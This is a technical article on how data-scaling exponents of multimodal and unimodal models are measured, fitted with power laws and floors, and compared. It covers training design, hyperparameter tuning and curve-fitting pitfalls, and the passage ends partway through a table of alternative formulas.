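# Data-scaling exponents of multimodal and unimodal models: how power laws are fitted, compared and extrapolated

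## What a data-scaling exponent is and why models are compared by it

A data-scaling exponent describes how quickly a machine-learning model's error falls as its training set grows. Researchers estimate it by training the same kind of model on sets of different sizes and fitting a curve to the measured errors. They then extend the curve to predict the error after training on a still larger set. Unimodal models learn from a single kind of data (a modality), such as text, images or audio, while multimodal models learn from two or more. Researchers compare the exponents of the two to judge which will gain more from further data. This comparison is difficult, partly because researchers use "exponent" for several different measurements.

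### The learning curve and its formula

Developers judge a model on examples kept out of its training, and the error on those examples is the test loss. For most of the models discussed here, this loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, averaged over the test examples. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 possible answers has a loss of ln 1,000, about 6.9.

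Plotting test loss against training-set size gives the learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average over many training sets of each size, since any single set may be unusually good or bad by chance. They distinguish it from the training curve, which tracks one run as it goes through its data, though many practitioners use "learning curve" for both.

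The size of the training set, D, is a count of examples (say, labelled photographs) or of tokens. Tokens are the pieces into which text, images or sound are cut before a model processes them. A text token is usually a word or part of a word. For other modalities, researchers choose how finely to cut the data. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, used 1,024 tokens for each image and 50 for each second of speech, while Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, used 40 for each second of audio. An hour of speech therefore counts as 180,000 tokens in the first study and 144,000 in the second.

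The usual formula for the curve is

L = E + B/D^β

where L is the test loss. E is the floor, the loss that remains in the fit however much data the developers add; many papers call it the irreducible loss. B is the prefactor, a constant that sets the height of the curve above the floor at a given D. The exponent, β, sets how fast that height shrinks. The part of the loss above the floor, L − E, is the reducible loss, and it is the only part that more data can remove.

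Most recent studies add a term for model size, A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) holds N fixed and includes that term in the floor. This is convenient, but a small model then has a higher floor than a large one, and some of the loss that looks irreducible disappears as the model grows.

Multiplying the amount of data D by k divides the reducible loss by k^β, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. That is 4 times as much at β = 0.5 and 1,024 times as much at β = 0.1. For example, if a model has a loss of 3.0 and a floor of 2.0, reaching a loss of 2.5 at β = 0.5 takes four times the data, and reaching 2.25 takes sixteen times. At β = 0.1, reaching the same losses takes about a thousand times and about a million times the data.

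Comparing models by β rather than B is also more practical because β does not depend on the units of data or loss. Counting data in tokens instead of examples, with a fixed number of tokens per example, changes B but not β. Switching the loss from one unit of information to another also leaves β unchanged. This makes β easier to compare across studies, but β changes when the error measures something different, and studies often differ in what they measure.

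### Three regions, and a line that is only sometimes straight

The formula describes the middle of a learning curve better than its ends. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) divides the curve into three parts. In the first, the model has very little data and does no better than guessing. In the paper's tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this lasted until the training set held roughly 25 images per category, or 25,000 in total. Up to that point, adding images barely improved the test loss.

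The power-law region comes next, where each doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same proportion. With still more data, the curve flattens as the loss approaches its floor. The group saw this flattening in real tasks only when they kept the model small. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. They reached the floor set by the data itself, for instance by mislabelled examples, only in toy problems. Villalobos (2023) concludes in *Scaling laws literature review* that a plain power law models the middle region well but misses the transitions on either side.

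On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law with no floor is a straight line with slope −β. Many people picture an exponent as this slope, which is misleading when there is a floor. With a floor, the slope at any point is −β multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, (L − E)/L. In the earlier example, the model has a loss of 3.0 and a floor of 2.0, so a third of its loss is reducible. If its β is 0.34, the slope is only about −0.11, and the curve gets flatter as the data grow. Two researchers can therefore fit the same points and report exponents that differ by a factor of three, depending on whether their formula includes E.

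### Where the measured exponents came from

*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) traces learning curves to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of 1885 and to the engineer T. Wright, who noticed in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction each time total output doubled. Theorists studying learning machines mostly derived power laws with exponents of 0.5 or 1.

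The 2017 study, done at the Chinese technology company Baidu, tested on a large scale whether real neural networks behaved that way. The group cut each data set into random subsets, each about twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset, they searched for the model size that did best on a fixed validation set. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. They found power laws in all four domains they tested, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, well below what theory predicted. The table gives some of their values, with the halving rule applied to each. They fitted these curves without a floor, so the last column refers to halving the whole error.

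| Task and error measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word (cross-entropy) | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character (cross-entropy) | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| German-to-English translation (error per token) | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition (error per character) | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Image classification (wrong first guess) | 0.309 | about 9 times |

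In that study, the design of the network hardly affected the exponent. Word-prediction models with quite different designs all gave 0.066 to within one percent, and a better design lowered the error curve without changing its slope. This encouraged the idea that β depends on the task and the data, and that the model only sets B. The exponent also varied with the error measure. For the same image classifiers, β was 0.309 for wrong first guesses, 0.35 for cross-entropy, and 0.488 when a miss counted only if the right category was absent from the model's top five guesses.

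Novikov offers a simple model of why the data should matter so much. In it, a learner can handle a situation only if it has met that situation before. After t examples, its error is the chance that the next situation is new, which is the sum over all situations of p(1 − p)^t, where p is how often each one occurs. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If a few are common and a long tail of others is rare, it falls as a power law, and the shape of the tail determines the exponent. Novikov concedes that the model leaves out generalisation, which is a major omission. Regardless of this model, quite different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a learner's curve does not reveal how it works internally. A steeper exponent for a multimodal model might reflect its data more than how it combines modalities.

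Later work has superseded the 2017 numbers and refined the formula. Villalobos recounts that Rosenfeld and colleagues combined model size and data size in one equation, that Kaplan and colleagues fitted such laws to language models, and that in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues used better training settings and larger runs to show that Kaplan's recommendations were suboptimal. Including a floor in the formula also became standard. Khandelwal and colleagues do so and get β = 0.34 for text, five times the 2017 value for words. The models and data also differ, but the lack of a floor in the 2017 fit probably accounts for much of the gap. Viering and Loog are more cautious about the power law, calling it no more than a good candidate. They point out that the 2017 study tested no other formula and didn't measure how well its own fitted.

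### Three things called a multimodal model

Fusion models take in several inputs and predict one label. Ma and Narayanan train one on photographs paired with questions to pick one of 3,129 possible answers. The loss is the cross-entropy on that answer, and D counts examples, with a photograph and its question counting as two. The exponent describes how fast the error on this single task falls as the number of labelled examples grows. Training the same system on the questions alone is easy and gives a closely comparable unimodal model.

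Aghajanyan's group and Khandelwal's both study generative models, which predict the next token in a stream that may contain text, image and sound tokens. Such a model has a separate exponent for each modality. Khandelwal and colleagues fit a formula with its own floor to each one and obtain exponents of 0.34 for text, 0.51 for vision and 0.52 for audio, where D counts only that modality's tokens. It is fair to compare how fast text loss falls in such a model and in a text-only model. Comparing the first model's vision exponent with the text-only model's text exponent is harder to justify, because the two losses measure errors on different kinds of token. Khandelwal and colleagues also expect their coefficients to depend on the tokenizers they chose.

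Matching models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, learn which caption belongs to which image. Studies of how they scale usually measure error on tasks the models were never trained for, rather than the matching loss. One such task is zero-shot classification, in which the model names the object in a photograph by picking the category description that fits it best. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) fitted such errors against total training compute, which depends on both model size and the number of image-caption pairs processed. On ImageNet the exponent was 0.16 for OpenAI's models, trained on a private data set, and 0.11 for their own, trained on public data. On retrieving the right picture from a standard set, OpenAI's models had the lower exponent, 0.05 against 0.08. The exponent of a matching model therefore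 depends on the model, the training set and the test task, and it is often not strictly a data exponent. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) also fits error against the number of samples seen, using a formula with an error floor and an extra constant for the chance-level error of an untrained model.

### The question and who asks it

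If a multimodal model has a steeper learning curve than a unimodal model and the same error floor, it will eventually do better as data increase. But floors are seldom equal, and the point where it pulls ahead may lie beyond any existing data set. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of a simple and a more complex classifier on 36 data sets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with the complex classifier ahead when data were plentiful. On those 15, testing only at one small size would have favored the simple classifier, even though it did worse with more data.

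People who have to pay for data have the most obvious reason to ask how much more of it would help. Viering and Loog cite uses in machine translation and medicine, where researchers extend a learning curve to decide how many examples to collect and when to stop. The same question now arises for multimodal models in health research. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) reports that models combining many kinds of measurement beat single-modality ones on UK Biobank, a large British health database, and suggests that the amount of data may be part of the reason. *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026) proposes a scaling law, not yet tested by experiment, for models that combine patient records with readings from wearable devices. The law has one term for the number of patients and another for the total days of wearable recording, so fitting it would show which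 of the two is worth paying more for.

Model builders use fitted slopes for similar reasons. In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained over 150 vision-language models on top of 34 existing language models. They fitted benchmark accuracy against the logarithm of the amount of image-and-text data, with a slope that depends on the underlying language model. Language models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) started lower but gained more from each increase in data, so the group recommends them. This is the steeper-curve argument, with a slope in accuracy in place of β. Khandelwal and colleagues use their fitted exponents to plan a data mixture. For 15 trillion text tokens, 1 trillion vision tokens and 500 billion audio tokens, with equal weight on all three modalities, they calculate from their law that the best mixture uses only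 9.7 trillion of the text tokens, with 2.6 passes over the vision data and 5.3 over the audio.

Forecasters of AI progress want to do the same arithmetic over a longer range. In an early attempt, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) used the 2017 exponents to estimate how much data five kinds of system would need to reach targets set by experts. Cutting an image classifier's error from 19.4 to 5 percent would take 81 times the data. Cutting a character-level language model's loss from 1.30 to 0.70 bits, a smaller proportional reduction, would take 971 times the data, or 3.4 trillion characters, because its exponent was much smaller. A forecaster who expects fresh text to run short would want to know whether images, video and sound have steeper curves than text, and whether training on them together would make the text curve steeper.

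## Training the models that supply the points

Each point on a learning curve is the loss of at least one model that researchers trained for the purpose. They choose the training-set sizes, draw the subsets, pick a model size, tune the training settings, repeat the runs and measure every model on the same test examples. A mistake that raises the reducible loss by the same proportion at every training-set size changes only the prefactor, B, but one that affects small sizes more than large ones changes the exponent, β. If researchers handle any of these steps differently for a multimodal model and the unimodal model they compare it with, that difference may account for part of the gap between the two exponents.

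### Sizes and subsets

When researchers know the floor, fitting β means fitting a straight line through the points on logarithmic scales. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use standard regression algebra to work out how much each point affects the slope. A point's influence grows with its distance from the middle of the range, so errors at the smallest and largest sizes change β the most, while an error in the middle barely changes it.

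These errors change the fitted β less when the dataset sizes span a wide range. Suppose somebody trains models at five dataset sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the smallest run ends with a loss 1 percent too high. If a third of that loss is reducible, the reducible part is 3 percent too high. The fitted β then rises by about 0.003 if the sizes span a factor of 1,000, and by about 0.015 if they span a factor of 5.

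Multimodal studies often cover a short range of data sizes. Khandelwal and colleagues trained text-only models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, but vision-only and audio-only models on 5 to 25 billion, in steps of 5 billion. Equal steps bunch the points at the upper end of a logarithmic scale, which gives the smallest run the most influence on the fit. In a single curve fitted to those sizes, the same 1 percent error at 5 billion tokens would raise β by about 0.018. The group fitted many runs at six model sizes together, which averages out some of the error. Ma and Narayanan doubled the data at each step, from 8,000 to 256,000 examples in one task, so their points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

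The subsets can be nested, so that each one contains the one before, or independent. Partin, Brettin and colleagues (2020) nested theirs in *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* to imitate a laboratory that keeps adding measurements. They shuffled the data, set aside a tenth for validation and a tenth for testing, and took usually ten increasingly large subsets of the rest. They did this for 20 shuffles, so most pairings of a model type with a data set required 200 trained models.

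When subsets are nested, each containing the smaller ones, the errors of the points on a curve are correlated. If the smallest subset contains unusually easy examples, so does the next one, and neighbouring points err in the same direction. The curve then looks smoother than it should, and the scatter around it underestimates the uncertainty of β. Independent subsets avoid this, but they make the differences between neighbouring sizes noisier. Reshuffling 20 times mostly removes the problem, because the spread between shuffles shows the real uncertainty.

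Language-model researchers get nested subsets with little extra work, since everything a model has seen partway through its only pass over the text is included in what it will have seen later. Lourie and colleagues save each run at eight evenly spaced moments. From each saved copy, they continue training briefly while reducing the learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the parameters) to nearly zero. One run provides finished models at eight data sizes. Without this final phase, the eight points would lie on a training curve, not a learning curve in Viering and Loog's sense.

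### Model size must vary separately from data

Ma and Narayanan fixed one model size per task, ranging from 476,000 to 210 million parameters, so β is the only exponent to estimate. Partin's group also controlled for size, giving their two neural networks 4.254 and 4.250 million parameters. Researchers who want to predict how larger models will perform have to vary both N and D.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues recommended training language models on about 20 tokens per parameter. Many groups have since used one fixed ratio, or a few, for the small runs to which they fit their curves. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why that goes wrong. If every run has D = kN, the formula becomes

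L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

and both terms now depend on N alone. Hoffmann's group reported α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. With those exponents, the two terms drift apart by only 18 percent when N grows 15-fold, so the fit can credit almost any share of the improvement to model size and the rest to data. If α and β are equal, the terms merge into (A + B/k^α)/N^α, and no number of runs can separate A from B.

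The remedy is to use several widely spaced ratios. Kricheli and colleagues give a test that researchers can run before training any models. They take a value of β from earlier work, compute x = k^(−β) for each planned ratio k, and check that the variance of the x values is at least (1 + the mean of x²)²/100. With this tolerance of 100, the worst-determined combination of A and B can have up to 100 times the variance of the best-determined one.

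With β = 0.28, ratios of 20 and 400 give x values of 0.43 and 0.19. Their variance is 0.015, above the required 0.012, so the design passes. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail, with a variance of 0.006 against a required 0.013. Adding ratios between the two ends doesn't help, because it reduces the variance. The test is only a first screen, because it ignores the model sizes. An exact calculation for the group's own ten sizes gives 80 for the 20-and-100 design, which is within the tolerance. The group screened 24 published designs, and 11 passed.

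They also trained about 1,900 small language models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five text datasets. One set of runs used twelve fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other used a grid of ten model sizes and twelve data sizes. They fitted four versions of the scaling law to each set and predicted the loss of runs held out of both. R² in the table is the share of the variation in loss that the fitted law accounts for.

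| Average over all fits | Fixed ratios | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| R² on the runs used for fitting | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| R² on held-out runs | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| Typical error on held-out runs (root mean square) | 0.237 | 0.156 |

The fixed-ratio design fitted its own runs better than the grid did, but it predicted new runs less accurately. The grid gave the better prediction in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons, though these reuse the same trained models and so are far from independent. The group fitted training loss, averaged over the last 100 batches of each pass through the data, whereas most studies would use test loss. On the Wikipedia text, the fixed-ratio fit implied that the best model size grows with computing power at an exponent of 0.36, while the grid fit implied an exponent of 0.68.

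It is less clear that this carries over to large models. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from ten public collections of training runs, the grid-like subsets did better only about half the time. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) do support the general point in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, where they refitted existing runs after removing some of the token-to-parameter ratios. The fitted optimum at large scale was below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs at 18 or fewer, and above 22 when they kept only runs at 22 or more.

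Khandelwal and colleagues vary model size and token count separately, with text-only runs ranging from about 1 to about 220 tokens per parameter. Mixing modalities creates a similar problem, because the amount of vision data can rise in step with its share of the mixture. In their runs with 100 billion total tokens, 10 billion vision tokens always means a 10 percent share, so those runs alone cannot separate the effects of the two. The group also trained vision-only models and models on an even mixture of 25 billion tokens each of text and vision, so the amount of vision data does not determine its share across the full set of runs.

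### Tuning at each size

Before each run, researchers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the batch size (how many examples the model processes between updates). The learning-curve formula describes the best loss a model can reach at each training-set size, so poorly chosen hyperparameters put a point above the curve.

Lourie and colleagues measured how the number of hyperparameter configurations tried affects a fitted scaling law. They trained language models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, drawing seven hyperparameters at random for each configuration, and fitted the law to the best results. They then checked its predictions on larger models, up to 268 million parameters. With 4 configurations at each model size, no law was visible. With 16, the points were still too scattered for a reliable fit. With 64, a law appeared but predicted the larger models poorly. Its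 predictions were accurate only with 256.

The other refinements mattered once the search was thorough. Picking the best configuration for each combination of model size and data size, instead of one best run per model size, halved the mean squared error on the 268-million-parameter model. Letting the learning rate decay at the end of training cut the error by 98 percent. The law was recognisable without either refinement, but not when the search covered only 4 configurations. Counting the parameters in six different ways made little difference.

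Small models need more tuning than large ones because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues describe this with an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which counts the independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss. Ignoring random variation between runs, the expected gap between the best of M random tries and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). In their experiments, γ was around 2 for the small models and fell to 1 for the large ones. Matching the expected gap from 100 tries at γ = 2 takes about 14 tries at γ = 1 and about 860 at γ = 3.

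So if researchers make the same modest number of tuning attempts at every size, the small runs end up furthest above their best loss, which makes the curve too steep and β too large. When only the data grow, the effect depends on the model's size. In the group's experiments, adding data nearly closed the tuning gap for a large model but narrowed it only slightly for a small one. A data-only learning curve is therefore most likely to look too steep when the model is large.

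The ablation measures how well the law predicts loss, not how well it recovers β. Its runs also cover a narrow range, roughly 15 to 40 tokens per parameter after the group discarded the shortest runs. Those ratios fail the screen that Kricheli and colleagues propose, so even the 256-configuration fit may not separate the data exponent from the model-size exponent well.

A close fit does not prove that the models were well tuned. In their survey, Li and colleagues compared tuning the learning rate for each run with using a single rate for all runs, and the fitted laws differed dramatically. The smallest fitting error came from a fixed rate of 0.001, which was the best value for their largest models.

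### How unequal tuning creates a false difference

Suppose a multimodal and a unimodal model both have a true exponent of 0.30, and researchers train both over a tenfold range of data. They tune the unimodal model well but try fewer settings for the multimodal one, so its reducible loss is 20 percent too high at the smallest dataset size and 2 percent too high at the largest. Its fitted exponent is then about 0.37, which implies that it needs 6.5 times the data to halve its reducible loss, while the unimodal model needs 10 times. The poorer tuning raises the multimodal model's loss at every size but makes it seem to improve faster with more data.

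Giving both models the same number of tries may not be enough, because a multimodal model usually has more settings, such as a separate encoder for each modality and a weight for each part of the loss. If one of these adds an effective hyperparameter, the multimodal model needs several times as many tries to get equally close to its best loss. Lourie and colleagues studied only text models, so their results don't show whether multimodal models have a higher γ. It is safer to keep tuning each model at each size until further tries stop lowering the loss.

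Partin and colleagues found that tuning changed a fitted curve, although both models they compared use the same inputs. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds many small decision trees together, once with default settings and once with tuned ones. On one of their data sets, the fitted curves predicted that doubling the data would cut the error by 0.01 percent with the default settings and by 4.08 percent with the tuned ones. Poor tuning made the curve too flat here, probably because the default settings limit how complex the trees can become. Whether poor tuning makes a curve too flat or too steep depends on where along the curve the settings are worst.

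Partin's group tuned only once per model and data set, on 80 percent of the data, so the smaller subsets used settings chosen for a nearly full set. That favours the large sizes and may have steepened the tuned curves somewhat. Khandelwal and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size with a published formula. After a sweep, they adopted a version that gave the lowest loss, or close to it, at all scales and for all three modalities. Their smallest model has 457 million parameters, well above the sizes where Lourie's group found tuning hardest. I expect the errors from this method to be small, but the formula could still come closer to the lowest loss for text than for audio.

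### Seeds and the test set

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, which determines the model's initial parameters and often the order of its data. Runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different losses. Khandelwal and colleagues trained their smallest and largest models on 30 billion tokens with three seeds each, found that the loss varied by less than 0.3 percent, and used a single seed after that. By the earlier arithmetic, an error of that size in the smallest vision run would change β by about 0.005, much less than the gap between their text and vision exponents. But their vision runs start at 5 billion tokens, where the loss may well vary more between seeds. In the drug-response study, the scores varied most at the smallest sizes.

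Ma and Narayanan used three seeds for one task and five for the other two. In one of those tasks, the model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Some runs on this task never did better than guessing, more often when data were scarce, and Ma and Narayanan left them out of their plotted averages. Excluding them lowers the measured loss at small dataset sizes, which flattens the curve. A researcher comparing two models has to apply the same exclusion rule to both, and should report how many runs failed.

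Researchers then measure all the models on the same fixed test set. If the test examples changed from one training-set size to the next, a harder batch would look like a bend in the curve. A fixed set's peculiarities affect all the points, so they mostly change the fitted floor and prefactor. The content of the test set still determines what β describes. Khandelwal and colleagues test on 100 million tokens per modality, but their vision and audio sets also contain text, such as captions, which counts toward the loss. Their vision exponent therefore partly describes how fast the model learns to predict words.

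### Combining runs and dropping the smallest sizes

When there are several runs at each size, researchers have to reduce them to one point. Viering and Loog's definition uses the mean. One failed run can raise the mean a lot, and Partin and colleagues instead took the median of their 20 shuffles. Lourie and colleagues took the best run, which makes sense when the aim is the lowest achievable loss. But the best result keeps improving with the number of tries, so reporting the best of 50 configurations for one model and the best of 10 for another reintroduces the problem of unequal tuning.

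Including points from the flat guessing region at the smallest sizes lowers β. Partin's group identified this region by eye and discarded it. For two data sets they kept only subsets of at least 20,000 examples, and for the others the cut-offs were 50,000 and 100,000. They then weighted each remaining point by its number of examples, so on one data set the point at 20,000 counted 17 percent as much as the one at 115,863. This makes the fit follow the largest subsets more closely, and that end of the curve matters most for prediction.

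Another researcher might choose a different cut-off for the region where the networks are only guessing, and the points kept for the fit spanned only a four- to sevenfold range of data sizes. The study compared a network that processes gene activity and drug chemistry in separate branches with one that takes them in together. On one data set, the fitted curves predicted that doubling the data would cut the error of the two-branch network by 15.1 percent and that of the single-input network by 9.4 percent. On another, the predicted cuts were 5.0 percent for the two-branch network and 7.1 percent for the single-input network. Both networks had the same cut-off on each data set, so if one needs more data to get past guessing, its fit can include points where its error is still flat.

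Lourie and colleagues used a more defensible rule. They dropped the two smallest data sizes because doing so noticeably improved predictions for a set of mid-sized models, and they held out the largest model for the final test.

Readers often can't check such choices. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 40 describe the model training, 28 describe the curve fitting, and only 19 provide analysis code. The papers that report the number of points per fit used from 4 to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Only 17 papers provide the measured scores or the trained models, so outside researchers can't refit the curves in the other two-thirds with a different cut-off or choice of runs.

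## Fitting the power law: formulas, floors and error bars

To estimate the exponent β from losses measured at several training-set sizes, researchers choose a formula for the curve and a rule for scoring how far it misses the points, then look for the constants with the best score. Both choices affect the estimate. Suppose a model has a test loss of 0.400 after training on 1,000 examples, 0.195 after 10,000 and 0.130 after 100,000.

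### A straight line with no floor

The simplest formula is L = B/D^β, which is a straight line with slope −β on logarithmic axes. Researchers take the logarithm of each dataset size D and loss L, then use ordinary least squares to find the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. A standard equation gives this line directly, without a search.

In the example, the base-10 logarithms of the losses are −0.398, −0.710 and −0.886, and the least-squares line has β = 0.24. It predicts losses of 0.380, 0.216 and 0.123, which are about 5 percent too low at both ends and 11 percent too high in the middle. The points do not lie on a straight line, since β falls from 0.31 between 1,000 and 10,000 examples to 0.18 between 10,000 and 100,000. The fitted value is the average of the two.

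Fitting by least squares on the logarithm of the loss makes sense if repeated runs scatter by the same percentage at every dataset size. If they scatter by the same absolute amount, taking logarithms exaggerates the errors where the loss is low. An error of 0.01 is 2.5 percent of the loss at 1,000 examples and 7.7 percent at 100,000, so it looks about three times as large at the end of the curve. For this reason Li and colleagues advise against turning a power law into a straight line by taking logarithms, though they found the practice very common in the papers they surveyed.

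### Adding a floor

With a floor E, the logarithm of the loss E + B/D^β is not a straight line in log D, so researchers use non-linear least squares. A program starts from guessed values of E, B and β, computes the loss they predict at each dataset size, and adjusts them until the sum of squared errors stops falling. Researchers usually measure these errors in the loss itself rather than its logarithm, which suits noise of the same absolute size at every dataset size. Viering and Loog doubt that such noise can be Gaussian, because a loss normally can't fall below zero, and they advise caution with confidence intervals that assume it is.

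The scoring rule alone changes the exponent slightly. In the example with no floor, scoring the losses instead of their logarithms raises β from 0.24 to 0.27. A given percentage error counts more where the loss is large, so the curve follows the first point more closely.

The floor moves it much more. The table shows the slopes in the example after subtracting three different floors from the losses.

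| Assumed floor | Slope from 1,000 to 10,000 | Slope from 10,000 to 100,000 | Average | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 17 times |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9 times |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 times |

Subtracting a floor reduces small losses by a larger fraction than large ones, so a higher floor always makes the line steeper. Only a floor of about 0.10 makes the two slopes equal, so non-linear least squares returns L = 0.10 + 9.5/D^0.5, which passes through all three points.

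A perfect fit is no evidence for the formula here, because it has three constants and there are only three points. It also leaves nothing over from which to estimate the noise. Because the sizes are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, the floor has an exact expression:

E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²)/(L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

Three points are too few to estimate the floor and the exponent reliably at the same time, because a small change in one loss can shift both. If the middle loss were 5 percent higher, the floor would be 0.084 and β would be 0.42. If it were 5 percent lower, the floor would be 0.111 and β would be 0.59.

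### The Huber fit and its starting points

The most common method for language models comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022). Its formula has five constants because it includes the model-size term A/N^α, but the same method works for the three-constant formula without that term. For each run, z is the difference between the natural logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. The fit minimizes the sum over runs of the Huber loss, which is z²/2 when |z| is at most a threshold δ and δ(|z| − δ/2) when it is larger. Since the Huber loss grows only linearly for large errors, one bad run has less influence on the fit than it would with squared error. Hoffmann and colleagues considered this robustness important for predicting held-out runs.

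They set δ at 0.001, which corresponds to an error of 0.1 percent. Most errors in practice are larger, so the method comes close to minimising the average percentage error. It suits noise that is proportional to the loss and includes occasional outliers.

Robust fitting can hide evidence that the formula is wrong. If we use the Huber loss to fit a power law with no floor to the example, the line passes almost exactly through the outer two points and predicts 0.228 at the middle one, where the measured loss is 0.195. The middle point is the only sign that the curve bends, and the fit treats it as an outlier.

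The score also has many local minima, where a downhill search gets stuck. Hoffmann's group therefore ran L-BFGS, a standard search algorithm, from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

Their published constants were nevertheless inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the losses of 245 runs from the colours of a published chart, to within about 0.01, and refitted the formula to 240 of them. They got β = 0.366 and a floor of 1.82, where the original had 0.285 and 1.69. The higher floor goes with the steeper exponent, as in the three-point example. With the new exponent, halving the data term takes 6.7 times as much data instead of 11.4. One of the original team later explained that they had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them, which made the score so small that the algorithm's stopping rule ended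 the search too early.

The paper also printed β as 0.28, while its source file had 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding alone makes the data term 13 percent too large. A small change in β needs a matching change in B, so rounding only one of them shifts the whole curve.

Even a search that runs to the end may miss the best fit. To determine how close a fit is to the true minimum, *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the score of any fit in each box. It discards a box if this bound is higher than the best score so far. On four published sets of runs, the usual method with 3,125 starting points ended between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. On the runs from Meta's Llama 3, a grid of only 32 starting points did better than the grid of 3,125. Mlodozeniec and Frei also show that fits with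 nearly equal scores can give very different predictions beyond the measured sizes.

Li and colleagues found that a search on the reconstructed runs, started from Hoffmann's published constants, ended almost where it began, although the full grid found a better score. Switching the scoring rule among Huber, squared and absolute error mattered less than most other choices they tested, but it still led to a wide range of recommended data budgets. To rely less on any single fit, *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, a 2026 paper on batch size and training steps, splits its runs into five parts, fits the law five times with a different part left out, and averages the five predictions.

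### How much the floor matters in real fits

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) shows how the fitted exponent depends on the floor. To compare training algorithms, the team trained language models of 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text. Their horizontal axis is training compute, C, and they used 20 tokens per parameter throughout, so the exponent describes what happens when model and data grow together and is not β itself.

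They first fitted a single power law with a floor E, L = E + B/C^f, to the runs trained with AdamW, the standard training algorithm, then repeated the fit with different upper limits on E.

| Upper limit on the floor | Fitted floor | Exponent f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.118 | 0.050 |
| 1.00 | 0.372 | 0.055 |
| 2.00 | 0.885 | 0.068 |
| 95 percent of the lowest measured loss | 1.046 | 0.074 |

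The exponent fitted to the same runs rises by 54 percent from the top of the table to the bottom. The loosest limit gives an R² of 0.997, but its curve is systematically too low at small compute and too high at large compute.

The group then fitted the sum of two power laws plus a floor, which raised R² to 0.9999 and lowered the floor to 0.106. The steep term, with an exponent of about 0.21, accounts for most of the improvement at small scale, and the shallow term, with an exponent of about 0.03, accounts for most of it at larger scale. The earlier single exponent of 0.074 was a compromise between the two.

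I would not take 0.21 and 0.03 as the true values either. The two-term law has five constants, and its steep exponent drops to 0.125 when the group's compute count excludes the embedding parameters (the tables that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers). With that count, the single power law fits just as well, with an R² of 0.9998 for both laws.

The group's review of earlier work suggests that the floor explains much of the apparent disagreement about language models' exponents. Nearly all the studies that fit total loss with no floor report an exponent in compute of about 0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply about 0.15 for the reducible loss, but fitting their data with no floor also gives about 0.05. Ferbach and colleagues also fitted points read off a chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report and got 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one.

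### Formulas for the parts a power law misses

Adding a floor lets a power law fit the flat end of a learning curve but not the flat beginning, where the model is still guessing. Some learning curves may not follow a power law at all. Researchers have proposed several other formulas for these cases. In the table, I is the loss of a model that only guesses, and the remaining lowercase letters are constants to fit.

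| Name | Formula | Reason for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted power law | L = E + B/(D + s)^β | The curve stays almost flat until D is comparable to s |
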